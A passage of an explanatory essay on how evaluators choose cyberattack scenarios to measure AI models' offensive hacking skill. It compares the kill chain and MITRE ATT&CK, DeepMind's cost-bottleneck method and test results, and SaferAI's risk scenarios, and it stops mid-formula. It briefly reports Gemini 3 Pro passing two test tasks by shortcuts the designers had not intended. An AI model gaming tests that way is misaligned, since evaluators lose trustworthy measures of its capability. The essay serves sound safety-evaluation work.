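# Choosing representative cyberattack scenarios for testing what AI can do in offensive hacking

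## Why evaluators must choose, and the models of an attack they choose from

Companies that build large AI models, and some government bodies, test those models for skill at offensive hacking, which means breaking into computer systems, moving around inside them, and stealing or damaging what is there. They want to know how much a model could help a criminal or a hostile state, and how much it could do alone. Nobody can test a model on every kind of cyberattack, so each tester picks a few scenarios and treats the results as evidence about all the attacks left out. Each scenario specifies the attacker, the target, the route, and the goal.

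*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), gives three reasons for worry. A model can put sophisticated attacks within reach of less skilled people, let attackers work faster and against more targets, and act as an autonomous agent, which may create new kinds of threats. The paper's underlying argument is that AI can lower the cost of complex attacks by doing part of the work. Finding a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, can take an expert months, and expenses like that have kept such attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. Evaluators use "uplift" to mean how much AI adds to what an attacker could do without it. Some uplift is already on record. The October 2026 *Updates* from MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attacker behavior, list an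 AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among the catalogue's new entries.

The choice of scenarios can decide what a test finds. Rodriguez and colleagues gave 50 hacking challenges to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since overtaken, and it solved 11. It solved 4 of the 8 easy challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones, so a test using only the easy set would have shown a success rate of 50%, and one using only the hard set about 8%. The kind of task matters too. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that existing tests paid much attention to exploiting software flaws and little to scouting a target, evading detection or keeping access, where they thought models showed significant potential. A test with the same emphasis could accurately measure one part of an attacker's job but give a misleading picture of the rest.

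A tester needs some description of the full range of attacks to choose a sensible sample. Most evaluators use one of two models that security specialists built for defending networks, years before AI hacking became a concern.

### The kill chain

The older of the two comes from the defense contractor Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) borrows the term "kill chain" from US military doctrine, where it means the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike. The paper focuses on "advanced persistent threats", well-resourced groups that run intrusion campaigns over several years to get sensitive information. Its model divides an intrusion into seven phases in a fixed order.

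A well-known example is the theft of data on as many as 110 million customers of the American retailer Target in late 2013. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) sorted the events into the seven phases. The committee's majority staff worked from press reports and outside experts' analyses before Target had finished its own forensic examination, so parts of the right-hand column are conjecture.

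| Phase | What the attacker does | The Target breach |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | May have looked up Target's suppliers through ordinary internet searches |
| Weaponization | Packs malicious software into something deliverable | Probably hid it in an email attachment |
| Delivery | Gets the package to the victim | Emailed a refrigeration contractor that had access to Target's network, and obtained its login details |
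| Exploitation | Triggers the malicious code | Ran software on store payment terminals that recorded card data |
| Installation | Sets up lasting access | Kept a foothold and reached deeper systems, by unclear means |
| Command and control | Opens a channel for steering the attack from outside | Kept a line open to Target's network, by an unknown method |
| Actions on objectives | Does what the attack was for | Sent the stolen data to outside servers over two weeks |

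The model appeals to defenders because an attacker must get through every phase, so blocking any one of them stops the attack. Target had chances to block a phase when its security software raised alerts as the attackers installed the programs for moving data out, but the company did not act on the alerts. Hutchins and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, even a zero-day gains an intruder little if the defenders recognize the tools used in the other phases.

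The argument also applies to AI, but a score for one phase means little until the tester has said who is supposed to be using the model. A model that is excellent at exploitation but poor at everything else cannot complete an intrusion alone, yet it might greatly help a person who lacks only that skill.

The Target case also shows how much judgment it takes to assign an attacker's actions to phases. The Senate staff put the attackers' movement through the network under installation, whereas Hutchins and colleagues had put such movement in the last phase. The staff put the recording of card data under exploitation, although stealing that data was the thieves' goal. They also combined two break-ins, one at the contractor and one at Target, into a single chain. Two evaluators could just as easily assign the same test task to different phases, and would then disagree about which phases their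 tests covered.

### ATT&CK

MITRE's catalogue, ATT&CK, is much more detailed. It began in 2013 as a record of what attackers did on Windows networks once they were inside. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics, according to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the paper that explains the catalogue's design.

A tactic is an attacker's goal at some point in an attack, and a technique is a method of achieving it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls these the "why" and the "how". For example, getting a first foothold in a network is a tactic called Initial Access. Phishing is one technique for doing this, and phishing with an attachment is a sub-technique. Procedures are the lowest level, the specific ways in which real attackers have carried out a technique.

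The count of 14 tactics in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) is now out of date. MITRE split one tactic, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to its *Updates* for April 2026. The current version, released on October 13, 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for the networks of ordinary organizations. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have separate lists of 12 tactics each.

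Revisions like this can change what full coverage of the catalogue includes. Until 2019 ATT&CK had no tactic for disrupting or destroying systems, because MITRE had concentrated on the theft of information. A tester could therefore have covered every tactic in the 2018 catalogue without including any sabotage. In 2019 MITRE added a tactic called Impact in response to targeted ransomware, disk-wiping and large denial-of-service attacks.

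MITRE describes ATT&CK's tactics as unordered, unlike the steps of the kill chain, and notes that a single intrusion may not involve all of them, since an attacker's goals change along the way. Attackers can also return to a tactic they have already used. This is closer to how intrusions go, but the evaluator still has to arrange the steps ATT&CK names into an attack chain, the sequence from the first preparation to the final goal.

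The entries come largely from public reports about suspected advanced persistent threat groups, with some additions from researchers who study attack methods. This ties the catalogue to real attacks. But Strom and colleagues concede that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, so the number of entries under a tactic is a poor guide to how often attackers pursue it.

### Objections to the kill chain

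Engel's *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain* (2014) was the bluntest criticism of the older model. Engel argued that six of its seven phases concern the break-in, which takes relatively little time, while the last phase can involve thousands of small steps over months. The model also assumes that attackers use malicious software, so it doesn't fit dishonest employees or intruders who simply log in remotely. The first three phases happen where a defender can do nothing about them. Engel, who founded a company that analyzed behavior on networks, recommended that defenders buy systems for spotting intruders already inside.

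The last of these complaints is the weakest. Hutchins and colleagues had listed defenses for all three of the early phases, among them filters and watchful users at the delivery phase. Nor does the Target timeline fit Engel's account of time very well: the attackers had the contractor's login details at least two months before they entered Target's network, and lost their foothold there after about one month. (What they did in those two months is not public.)

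The complaint about insiders has held up better. *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency* (Malone, 2016) quotes Patrick Reidy, who spoke in 2013 on insider threats at the FBI, as saying that the model is excellent for external attacks but "doesn't exactly work for insider threats".

Two weeks after Engel, Mason (2014) replied in *Leveraging The Kill Chain For Awesome* that the usual criticisms were "technically correct" but that users can adapt the model. For example, a dishonest employee also does a kind of reconnaissance and exploits weak controls, and some security teams had already divided the last phase into smaller steps. Pols went further and designed a "Unified Kill Chain" in *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. This model has 18 stages, and an attack may skip some and repeat others (*Multi-Stage Attack Detection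 via Kill Chain State Machines*, 2021).

Mason's reply works for a security team that wants a shared way of talking about incidents. It helps an evaluator less, because once everyone adapts the model, two testers who both claim to cover the kill chain may mean different things. Engel's point about proportion also matters more for testing than for defense. A set with one task per phase would have six tasks on getting in and setting up, and only one on everything the attacker came to do. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* prefers ATT&CK because the kill chain is an idealized description that attackers do not always follow, and may be too simple for the variety of risks that AI brings. MITRE considers the two models complementary, with the kill chain giving the outline of an attack and ATT&CK the details, and evaluators often use both.

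### The forms a test can take

Having picked something to test, an evaluator must turn it into a task that a model can attempt.

Knowledge questions are the easiest form of test to run. The tester gives the model written questions about security and marks the answers. A good score shows that the model knows the subject, but not that it can use that knowledge to carry out an attack.

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security puzzle of the kind hackers solve in competitions. The model works on one problem in an isolated environment and tries to find a hidden string of text, the flag. Scoring is simple because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. But solutions to old puzzles circulate online, so a model may have seen them in training, which evaluators call contamination. Rodriguez and colleagues used unpublished challenges to reduce that risk.

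Other tasks use real software with a publicly documented vulnerability and test whether the model can locate or exploit it. The software is more realistic than a puzzle, but because the flaw is publicly documented, contamination is again a problem.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the attacker has to chain many steps together. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses cyber ranges to test new models. The model must decide for itself what to do next and recover from its mistakes, and if it gets stuck early, it never reaches the later steps.

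In an uplift study, some participants attempt a task with a model's help and others attempt it without, and the tester compares their results. No other form of test directly measures how much a model helps a human attacker. The result depends heavily on who takes part, since a novice and a professional need different kinds of help.

A tester can ask thousands of knowledge questions but can build only a few cyber ranges, because realistic tests take more resources to build. The choice of scenarios therefore matters most in the tests that look most like real attacks.

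### Three meanings of "representative"

Evaluators often call their chosen scenarios representative. This can mean that the scenarios are common in the real world, that they cover the full range of attacks, or that they exemplify the most harmful attacks. A set that does well by one standard can do badly by the others.

A set built on frequency includes attacks in proportion to how often they happen, so phishing would turn up often and an attack on a water utility hardly ever. Such a set suits the question of how AI will affect everyday cybercrime. The frequencies are hard to measure, though. MITRE's current release lists 57 campaigns in its catalogue for ordinary organizations and 10 in its catalogue for industrial control systems, but it includes only campaigns that somebody published and MITRE wrote up, so the true ratio could be very different.

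A set of scenarios chosen for spread includes some from every region of the space, such as every phase or every tactic, however rare. Evaluators call the share of the space that the tests touch "coverage", and they use it mainly to find blind spots. Strom and colleagues call coverage of every ATT&CK technique unrealistic and point out that a single technique may have many procedures. A model that fails at one procedure might succeed at another, so one failed test doesn't show that the model can't perform the technique.

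Scenarios that represent the worst harm help evaluators decide whether a model is safe to release, and with what safeguards. Frequency hardly matters here, because one attack that shut down a power grid could do more harm than a great many password thefts. Such attacks are rare, so evaluators have few records to draw on and rely more on expert judgment about what could happen.

Published selections often mix these aims. Rodriguez and colleagues chose attacks for their prevalence, their severity and the likelihood that AI would help with them. Each criterion is reasonable, but a set that combines all three is neither a fair sample of ordinary attacks nor a list of the worst ones, and readers should interpret scores on it accordingly.

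Evaluators have published five main ways of choosing scenarios. Google DeepMind started from records of real attacks and reduced them to seven attack types. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, wrote nine scenarios that combine different attackers, targets and methods. Some evaluators begin with a catalogue such as ATT&CK and try to cover as much of it as they can. Others test separate skills with CTF tasks and known vulnerabilities, without trying to reproduce a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute and others build cyber ranges and measure how far a model can get through a complete intrusion.

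## Choosing from recorded attacks: Google DeepMind's seven types

An evaluator who wants typical attacks can start with the ones people have already carried out. Rodriguez and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind because they thought defenders could do very little with the test results of the time. Suppose a model scores well on a puzzle in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. A company's security team might respond by buying tools that make its software harder to analyze, by changing its plans for handling break-ins, or by doing nothing. The score doesn't help the team decide, because the puzzle isn't based on an attack the company might face. If the task comes from a recorded attack instead, and the model can do the part that took the original attackers longest, defenders know which step of which attack has become easier.

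Basing scenarios on recorded attacks also gives others a way to check the evaluator's choices. People who invent scenarios may pick ones that are easy to build or frightening to read about, and those choices are hard to dispute without records. An evaluator who uses records can't easily justify leaving out phishing, even if it is awkward to test. Experts can also assess how much work each step of a past attack took, which is much harder for an attack that has never happened.

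### A price index for attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to how economists measure inflation. A statistics office can't follow every price in a country, so it picks a basket of goods that represents what people buy and prices the same basket every month. Because the contents stay the same, a change in the total reflects a change in prices, not in shopping habits. The office occasionally updates the basket to remove goods people no longer buy, such as typewriters.

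The paper's version is a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks. The counterpart of a good's price is the time, labor and specialist knowledge an attacker needs, plus the extra effort of repeating the attack against more targets. When a new model comes out, evaluators estimate how much it reduces these requirements. If they fall sharply for an attack, more people can carry it out, so it may well happen more often.

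The method is only partly like a price index. Statistics offices collect real prices and weight each item by how much people spend on it. Attackers don't publish their budgets, so the starting prices here are experts' estimates, and the evaluator has to infer any fall in price from a model's performance on test tasks. The attack types also have no weights, so the method produces a heat map rather than a single number for the cost of hacking. The map lists attack types down the side and the seven phases of the kill chain along the top, with shading to show where AI could cut costs.

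### Four stages, from records to defenses

Rodriguez and colleagues begin by selecting a set of recorded attacks. They go through these phase by phase, looking for bottlenecks, the phases that are hardest for attackers and give defenders the best chance of stopping them. They then assemble test tasks that require the skills an attacker needs at those bottlenecks. Finally, they run a model on the tasks and use its scores to estimate how much cheaper each phase could become.

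The method is appealing mainly because it focuses on bottlenecks. AI reduces the total effort of an attack far more by taking over months of expert work than by speeding up a step that was already quick. An evaluator with only a few dozen tasks can therefore focus them on the phases where a good score would matter most. The results are also more useful to defenders, who can strengthen the phase that AI has made easier, or have their own staff imitate an AI-assisted attacker in that phase to test whether anyone notices.

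Each stage uses the results of the one before, so a mistake in one stage affects the later ones. For example, an attack left out of the basket is not analysed for bottlenecks, turned into tasks or scored.

### The records and the seven types

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, had catalogued more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Rodriguez and colleagues analyzed these and added data from a database of major incidents and from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant learns about attacks by helping organizations recover from breaches, monitoring clients' networks and studying attackers, and it reconstructs the attacks in detail.

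The 12,000 attempts are unusual and valuable evidence of what attackers hoped to get from AI, but they don't show whether the attackers got it. They may also overrepresent one kind of attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues relied on analysis of AI-enabled attacks by known advanced persistent threat groups from more than 20 countries to judge how likely each scenario was, and such groups may behave differently from ordinary fraudsters.

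From this material the researchers picked seven types, using their three criteria of prevalence, severity and likely help from AI.

| Type | What it means | Examples in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricking people into giving up access or opening something harmful | Democratic National Committee email leak (2016) |
| Malware | Harmful software | WannaCry and NotPetya (2017), Black Basta (2024) |
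| Denial of service | Overwhelming a system so that its users can't reach it | Attacks on Dyn (2016) and GitHub (2018) |
| Man-in-the-middle | Secretly intercepting traffic between two parties | Superfish (2015), KRACK (2017) |
| SQL injection | Slipping commands to a database through a website's input | Heartland Payment Systems (2008), TalkTalk (2015) |
| Zero-day | Using a flaw unknown to those who could fix it | Stuxnet (2010), Sony Pictures (2014) |
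| Cross-site scripting | Getting a web page to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser | Roundcube and Netgear (both 2024) |

The paper justifies different types by different criteria. It includes SQL injection mainly for its high prevalence, and zero-days mainly for their severe consequences. It gives no scores on the three criteria, so a reader can't work out why it excluded some other type.

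The most surprising absence from the final seven types is supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker corrupts a product that the victims trust and lets the supplier deliver it. Rodriguez and colleagues name them among the attacks that the basket should represent, and they included the best-known example, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, in their study of costs.

### What each phase of an attack costs

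The researchers drew up a first list of likely bottlenecks from Mandiant's data, then checked it by asking experts to estimate the cost of 13 famous attacks. They picked attacks since 2010 that had led to, or could have led to, catastrophic loss of life, significant economic damage or state espionage. Two targeted critical infrastructure (Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid). Three were destructive or ransomware attacks (WannaCry, NotPetya and the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service). The other eight were espionage campaigns, such as SolarWinds, and large data breaches, such as the one at Target.

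Ten offensive security experts from Google each assessed two cases. Seven cases had two assessors and six had one. The experts received a detailed description of what the attackers did and achieved in each phase, and estimated what it would take a Google security expert of median skill, with no AI tools, to repeat it. For each phase, they gave a range in days of one person's work, listed any direct expenses such as equipment, and rated their own confidence. They also estimated the least a sophisticated attacker could spend. Where two experts had the same case, each read the other's reasoning and could revise their estimates. For the other six cases, a second expert gave anonymous feedback.

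Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and worked out each phase's share of the attack's total cost. They call a phase a bottleneck if its share is at least 10%.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% (11.00% without SolarWinds) | $525,000 ($16,500 without SolarWinds) |
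| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

At that salary, weaponization averages about five months of one person's work, and installation averages less than a week.

The 10% line applies to each attack separately, not to the averages. Exploitation averages just under 10%, but it was a bottleneck in four attacks. (The paper's wording suggests that each average covers only the attacks in which that phase was a bottleneck. For the shares, that can't be right. Four of them are below 10%, which would be impossible if every attack counted had reached 10%, and the seven shares add up to about 100%, as they should if they cover all 13 attacks.)

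Evaluators can use these shares to decide which skills to test first. On these averages, a model that only halved the cost of weaponization would make an attack about 18% cheaper, while one that only halved the cost of installation would save less than 2%. A high score on installation tasks could therefore look alarming even though installation accounts for little of an attack's cost.

Actions on objectives is the most expensive phase in dollars only because of SolarWinds. Without that attack, the phase costs less than the average for command and control. The two published shares imply that the experts attributed about 97% of the cost of SolarWinds to this final phase, so no other phase of that campaign was close to being a bottleneck. This fits Engel's complaint that the kill chain compresses months of an intruder's work into its last step. Which phase costs attackers most therefore depends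 on whether SolarWinds, one of 13 attacks, is included, and on whether one counts shares or dollars.

The 10% threshold is low. If an attack's costs were spread evenly over seven phases, each would account for about 14%, and all seven would count as bottlenecks, which is not what most people mean by the word. In practice, the experts' estimates produced 34 bottlenecks in 13 attacks, an average of about 2.6 per attack.

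A bigger limitation is that the survey left out part of what Rodriguez and colleagues count as cost. Their definition includes specialist knowledge, but the survey counted only days and dollars for someone who already had that knowledge. A step that takes a Google expert one day might stop a novice completely, even if it is a small share of the expert's total time. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, advises modelers in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to state what they assume about attackers, who range from novices to advanced persistent threat groups. Rodriguez and colleagues do state their assumption, and it makes the estimates for different attacks comparable. But it also makes the figures better evidence of where AI would save skilled attackers time than of who would become able to attack with AI's help.

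Hindsight may have lowered the estimates too, because the experts considered the route that had worked, while real attackers also spend time on routes that fail.

### The test and its results

Rodriguez and colleagues took their 50 CTF tasks from a private library belonging to Pattern Labs, a company that builds security tests for AI. In some tasks, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in a single service or machine. In others, it had to work without setting off detection systems, or combine several skills to reach a broader goal in a simulated network. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, could run one command at a time and had 30 turns per task. It succeeded if the flag appeared anywhere in its commands, their output or its own text.

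Besides the 4 easy tasks and 1 hard one in its total of 11, it solved 4 of the 28 medium tasks, which needed several steps, and two tasks so simple that they only checked whether it could follow instructions. The hard tasks can challenge even experienced professionals. (The paper's introduction has a different count, with 12 solved, including 6 easy tasks and no hard ones.)

The results varied more by skill than one might expect.

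| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% |
| Malware development | 30% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6.25% |

These percentages are based on very few tasks. If each task belongs to only one skill, the only group sizes that fit the published totals are 15, 10, 9 and 16, in the order of the table. The rate for information gathering would then be one success in nine tasks, and one more success would have doubled it.

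Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at staying hidden because those tasks depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. On other tasks, it often made simple syntax errors, fell back on generic strategies, or kept trying small variations of something that hadn't worked. They conclude that it could neither carry out a whole attack nor help much with a high-impact one. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) similarly conclude that the models available at the time were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

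Newer models have since scored much higher. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), by November 2025 Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard tasks and Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11. The comparison with 2.0 Flash isn't quite fair, because Flash models are Google's smaller, faster line, and Google gave the later models between 10 and 200 attempts at each task and counted one success as enough. On two of its 11, Gemini 3 Pro also found a shortcut that the designers hadn't intended, although Google's experts thought it could probably have solved both tasks properly. Even so, in eight months the hard tasks went from almost all unsolved to almost all solved. Evaluators call this saturation, because a test can no longer distinguish between leading models once they solve nearly everything in it.

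The old scores are still useful for checking whether the method is consistent, and in places it isn't. The model did best at avoiding detection, which Rodriguez and colleagues connect mainly with installation and with command and control. In the experts' survey, those two phases had the smallest shares of an attack's cost, together less than 10%. By the logic of the price index, a model that made both phases free would hardly change the total. Yet the researchers consider AI's help with evasion a substantial and underestimated threat. They may be right, because an attacker who gets caught loses everything already spent, but the survey covered only the cost of the work and not the chance of success.

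The choice of tasks also doesn't follow the costs very closely. The paper sorts 32 of the tasks by phase and treats the other 18 as variants of these. Eight of the 32 fall under exploitation, which accounted for about 10% of the average attack's cost, while only four fall under weaponization, which accounted for 36%. Some of the sorting is odd. For example, the paper puts gaining higher privileges on a machine under delivery, although an intruder would normally do that after getting in.

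### Are the seven types really attack chains?

Rodriguez and colleagues call their seven types "attack chain archetypes", but most of the seven don't run from first preparation to final goal.

The seven types overlap because they classify attacks in different ways. Phishing is a way of getting in, whatever the attacker does next. SQL injection and cross-site scripting each exploit a particular kind of software flaw, while "zero-day" describes a flaw by who knows about it. Denial of service is an effect on the victim, and malware is a tool used in all sorts of operations. Anyone sorting a year's incidents into these types would have to count some of them twice. The Target breach would count as phishing, because of the email to the contractor, and as malware, because of the software on the payment terminals. Stuxnet is listed as a zero-day attack but was also malware. An SQL injection flaw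 that nobody has reported is also a zero-day.

Three of the seven "chains" are small enough to appear as single steps within a phase in the paper's own list of 32 test tasks. SQL injection is one of the eight entries under exploitation, and man-in-the-middle and cross-site scripting are two of the four under delivery. No entry is named for phishing or denial of service. Two of the paper's example "attacks" are vulnerabilities: KRACK, a weakness in Wi-Fi security, and a flaw in Netgear's products.

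One can defend the list as shorthand for familiar sequences of steps. "A phishing attack" usually brings to mind someone researching the victims, preparing a message, sending it and using what comes back. The heat map also treats each type as a sequence, by setting it against all seven phases. If everyone pictured the same sequence, the label would be good enough for tracking costs.

The trouble is that a type doesn't fix the attacker, the target or the goal, and the cost depends on all of them. One phishing campaign might aim to empty a pensioner's bank account and another to reach the control room of a power company. They may begin in much the same way, but the second needs far more work afterwards. A statistics office prices a loaf of a certain weight, not "food", because otherwise it couldn't tell a change in price from a change in what it was buying. For the same reason, two evaluators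 who measured the cost of "phishing" a year apart could get different answers without AI having changed anything. (SaferAI later reworked the list into scenarios that do specify attackers and targets.)

The experts' survey can't supply the missing detail because it covered a different set of attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues grouped its 13 cases by target or goal, such as critical infrastructure or espionage, whereas the seven types mostly describe methods. Of the attacks the paper names as examples of its types, only WannaCry, NotPetya and Stuxnet are among the 13. None of the 13 is a denial-of-service attack, so no surveyed attack supports the heat map's row for that type. The map has rows for only six of the seven types and omits cross-site scripting.

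The 13 cases are also far from typical, since the researchers chose them for their impact. An attack that spreads around the world or stays hidden in government networks for months probably takes more preparation than an everyday theft, so the 36% share for weaponization may not hold for ordinary crime. There is a hint of this in the survey, where the bottlenecks in the large data breaches were spread more evenly across phases than in the other cases.

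If the aim is to prevent severe harm, though, choosing by impact makes sense. Each of the 13 cases has the particular attacker, target, route and goal that a scenario needs, and experts have estimated the cost of every phase. The 13 cases are arguably a better set than the seven types for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### What Google has revised

Rodriguez and colleagues describe the basket as evolving, and promise to keep updating the attack chains, the analysis of bottlenecks and the tests as attackers and models change.

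Google has since published a revision of the tests. It expected the first 50 tasks to become too easy, so it worked with the same outside company on a harder set. Google describes the new tasks as full simulated attacks, in which the model might have to scout a system, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and then exploit something else. The new tasks extend the tests to all seven types, which implies that the first 50 did not cover them all. Using full attacks partly answers the objection about chains, because a task that the model has to complete from beginning to end is a chain, whatever its type is called.

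Google also extended its cost analysis when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. Experts priced each phase of more than ten high-impact attacks, and Google estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. An evaluator can use both figures to calculate how much AI could lower an attack's cost, although the automation figure is a forecast, not a measurement.

Google has not changed its list of types in the same way. In November 2025 it was still using the original seven and had announced no replacement. There is a separate dispute about how well any list drawn from past attacks can represent attacks made with AI.

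The choice of task set mattered a great deal for Gemini 3 Pro. It solved 11 of the 12 old hard tasks, which put it over Google's alert threshold, a warning that a model may soon reach a dangerous level of capability. It completed none of the 13 attacks in the new set, and Google took this as confirmation that the model was still below that level. Statistics offices face a similar problem when they change the baskets of goods they use to track prices. They price the old and new baskets over the same period so that they can join the two series. Google ran both task sets on the same model, but a score of zero shows only that the new tasks are harder, not by how much, so results on one set can't be converted into results on the other.

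## Choosing by attacker, target and method: SaferAI's nine scenarios

Google's test results for Gemini 3 Pro describe what the model can do but not how much damage criminals would do with it. The damage depends on how many criminals would use the model, whom they would attack, what would stop them and how much the victims would lose.

A month after Google's report, SaferAI published two papers built around those questions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. They argue that a capability is only a source of risk. A model that writes excellent attack code adds little to losses if criminals can already buy such code cheaply, or if defenses stop the attack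 at a later step. A mediocre model might add a lot by helping thousands of fraudsters write better emails. Two skills that look harmless in separate tests may also be dangerous together. On this view, a scenario should trace the complete path from an attacker to a loss, and a test score matters only to the extent that the capability it measures changes that path.

Following an attack through to the loss it causes also makes it possible to estimate the risk that safeguards are meant to reduce. AI companies usually set a capability threshold and add safeguards when a model crosses it. Nobody has measured the risk at that point, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards have lowered it enough. American aviation rules, by contrast, limit the risk itself by requiring that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

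Estimates of loss are also useful because they can be proven wrong, whereas almost any outcome is compatible with a prediction of "significant" uplift. If modelers predict a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses don't change, they know they should recheck their assumptions.

### From 560 combinations to nine

Murray and colleagues describe each attack by its attacker, its target and its method, which they call the vector. They considered adding the attacker's intent and the target's defenses, but decided that the first three largely determine both.

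SaferAI borrowed its scale of attackers from RAND (2024), an American research organization that devised it to help AI companies protect their models from theft. The scale has five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). OC1 is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000, OC2 is one to three people with about $10,000, and OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. OC4 is a leading institution with hacking capabilities. OC5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which can involve a thousand specialists, years of work and up to $1 billion.

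RAND rates operations rather than attackers, because a state agency can also run a cheap operation. SaferAI rates attackers by their most capable operations, so an OC3 attacker is one whose operations reach OC3 at most. RAND's experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 operations could achieve than about what OC4 and OC5 operations could, so scenarios about the strongest attackers have a less certain basis.

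For targets, the researchers took official American and British lists of critical sectors and grouped together those with similar systems, attackers and consequences. That gave four groups:

- organizations with money or valuable data, such as banks and healthcare providers
- targets of interest to states, such as defense contractors and government offices
- industries that depend on control systems, such as energy and water
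- transport and emergency services

SaferAI started its list of methods with DeepMind's seven types. Some of these are only single steps of an attack, so SaferAI worked with security experts to expand the list into fuller methods such as ransomware, business email fraud, and sabotage of industrial equipment.

Murray and colleagues give the number of possible combinations as 560, which equals five attacker levels times the 16 sectors on the American list times seven attack types. Using four groups instead of the 16 sectors would give 140. To narrow these down, they preferred attacks that had been common in the past and removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also removed near-duplicates and scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list over several rounds.

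| | Attacker | Target | Method and aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Small or medium-sized business, or regional bank | Uses phishing to divert payment of a genuine invoice |
| 2 | OC2 | Small or medium-sized organization with sensitive data | Gets in with purchased login details, steals data and demands money not to publish it |
| 3 | OC2 | Small or medium-sized business | Steals login details through phishing and sells them to other criminals |
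| 4 | OC3 | Bank, retailer, telecom or internet company | Overwhelms its services for hours or days, sometimes for a ransom |
| 5 | OC3 | Business with 75 to 250 employees | Breaks in through a public website or application, then steals and encrypts data for ransom |
| 6 | OC3 | Business with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Same as 5 |
| 7 | OC4 | Regional electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers | Moves from office systems to control systems and cuts off power |
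| 8 | OC4 | Electricity company with 7 to 9 million customers in several states | Same as 7 |
| 9 | OC5 | Large aerospace and weapons contractor | Steals designs, using malware that keeps rewriting itself |

These are much closer to complete scenarios than DeepMind's types. They split "phishing" into two attacks with different aims, and an expert can sensibly estimate the damage from each.

Scenarios 5 and 6 have the same attacker and method but victims of different sizes, and so do 7 and 8. Murray and colleagues paired them to find out whether AI lets attackers move up to larger, better-defended victims, which they call "target uplift". If AI helped equally against small and large companies, the two estimates should rise together. If it mainly removed whatever had kept a gang away from large companies, the estimate for large ones should rise faster. (Size brings other differences with it.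 The larger business has stronger defenses, and the gang hopes for an average ransom of about $1 million instead of $100,000.)

The pairs account for four of the nine scenarios, and coverage elsewhere is thin. Six scenarios involve the first group of targets. Both infrastructure scenarios concern American electricity companies, so water and chemical plants don't appear, and no scenario covers transport or emergency services. The researchers give their rules for narrowing the list but don't say which combinations each rule removed, so someone else applying the same rules might choose a different nine.

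Scenario 3 also departs from SaferAI's principle. The thief only sells the login details, but most of the harm comes when somebody uses them. The researchers modeled the theft in some detail but made rougher assumptions about what the buyers would do, counting only ransomware. They suggest that future work could link scenarios, so that the output of one attack feeds into the next.

### How a scenario becomes a number

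For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimate the expected loss in a year by multiplying four factors:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

AI could raise any of the four factors by bringing in new criminals, letting each one attack more often, improving their chances of success or helping them find more valuable data to steal. Because the factors multiply, a 10% rise in each would increase the expected loss by 46%.

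ATT&CK comes in through the third factor. The researchers went through the 14 tactics that the catalogue had at the time and kept those where a failure would sink the whole attack. An attempt succeeds only if every remaining tactic succeeds, so the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ is success in the first tactic, and P(s₂ | s₁) is the chance of success in the second given success in the first. For each tactic, experts need to consider only the one before it, because an attacker who succeeded in that one must have succeeded in all the earlier ones.

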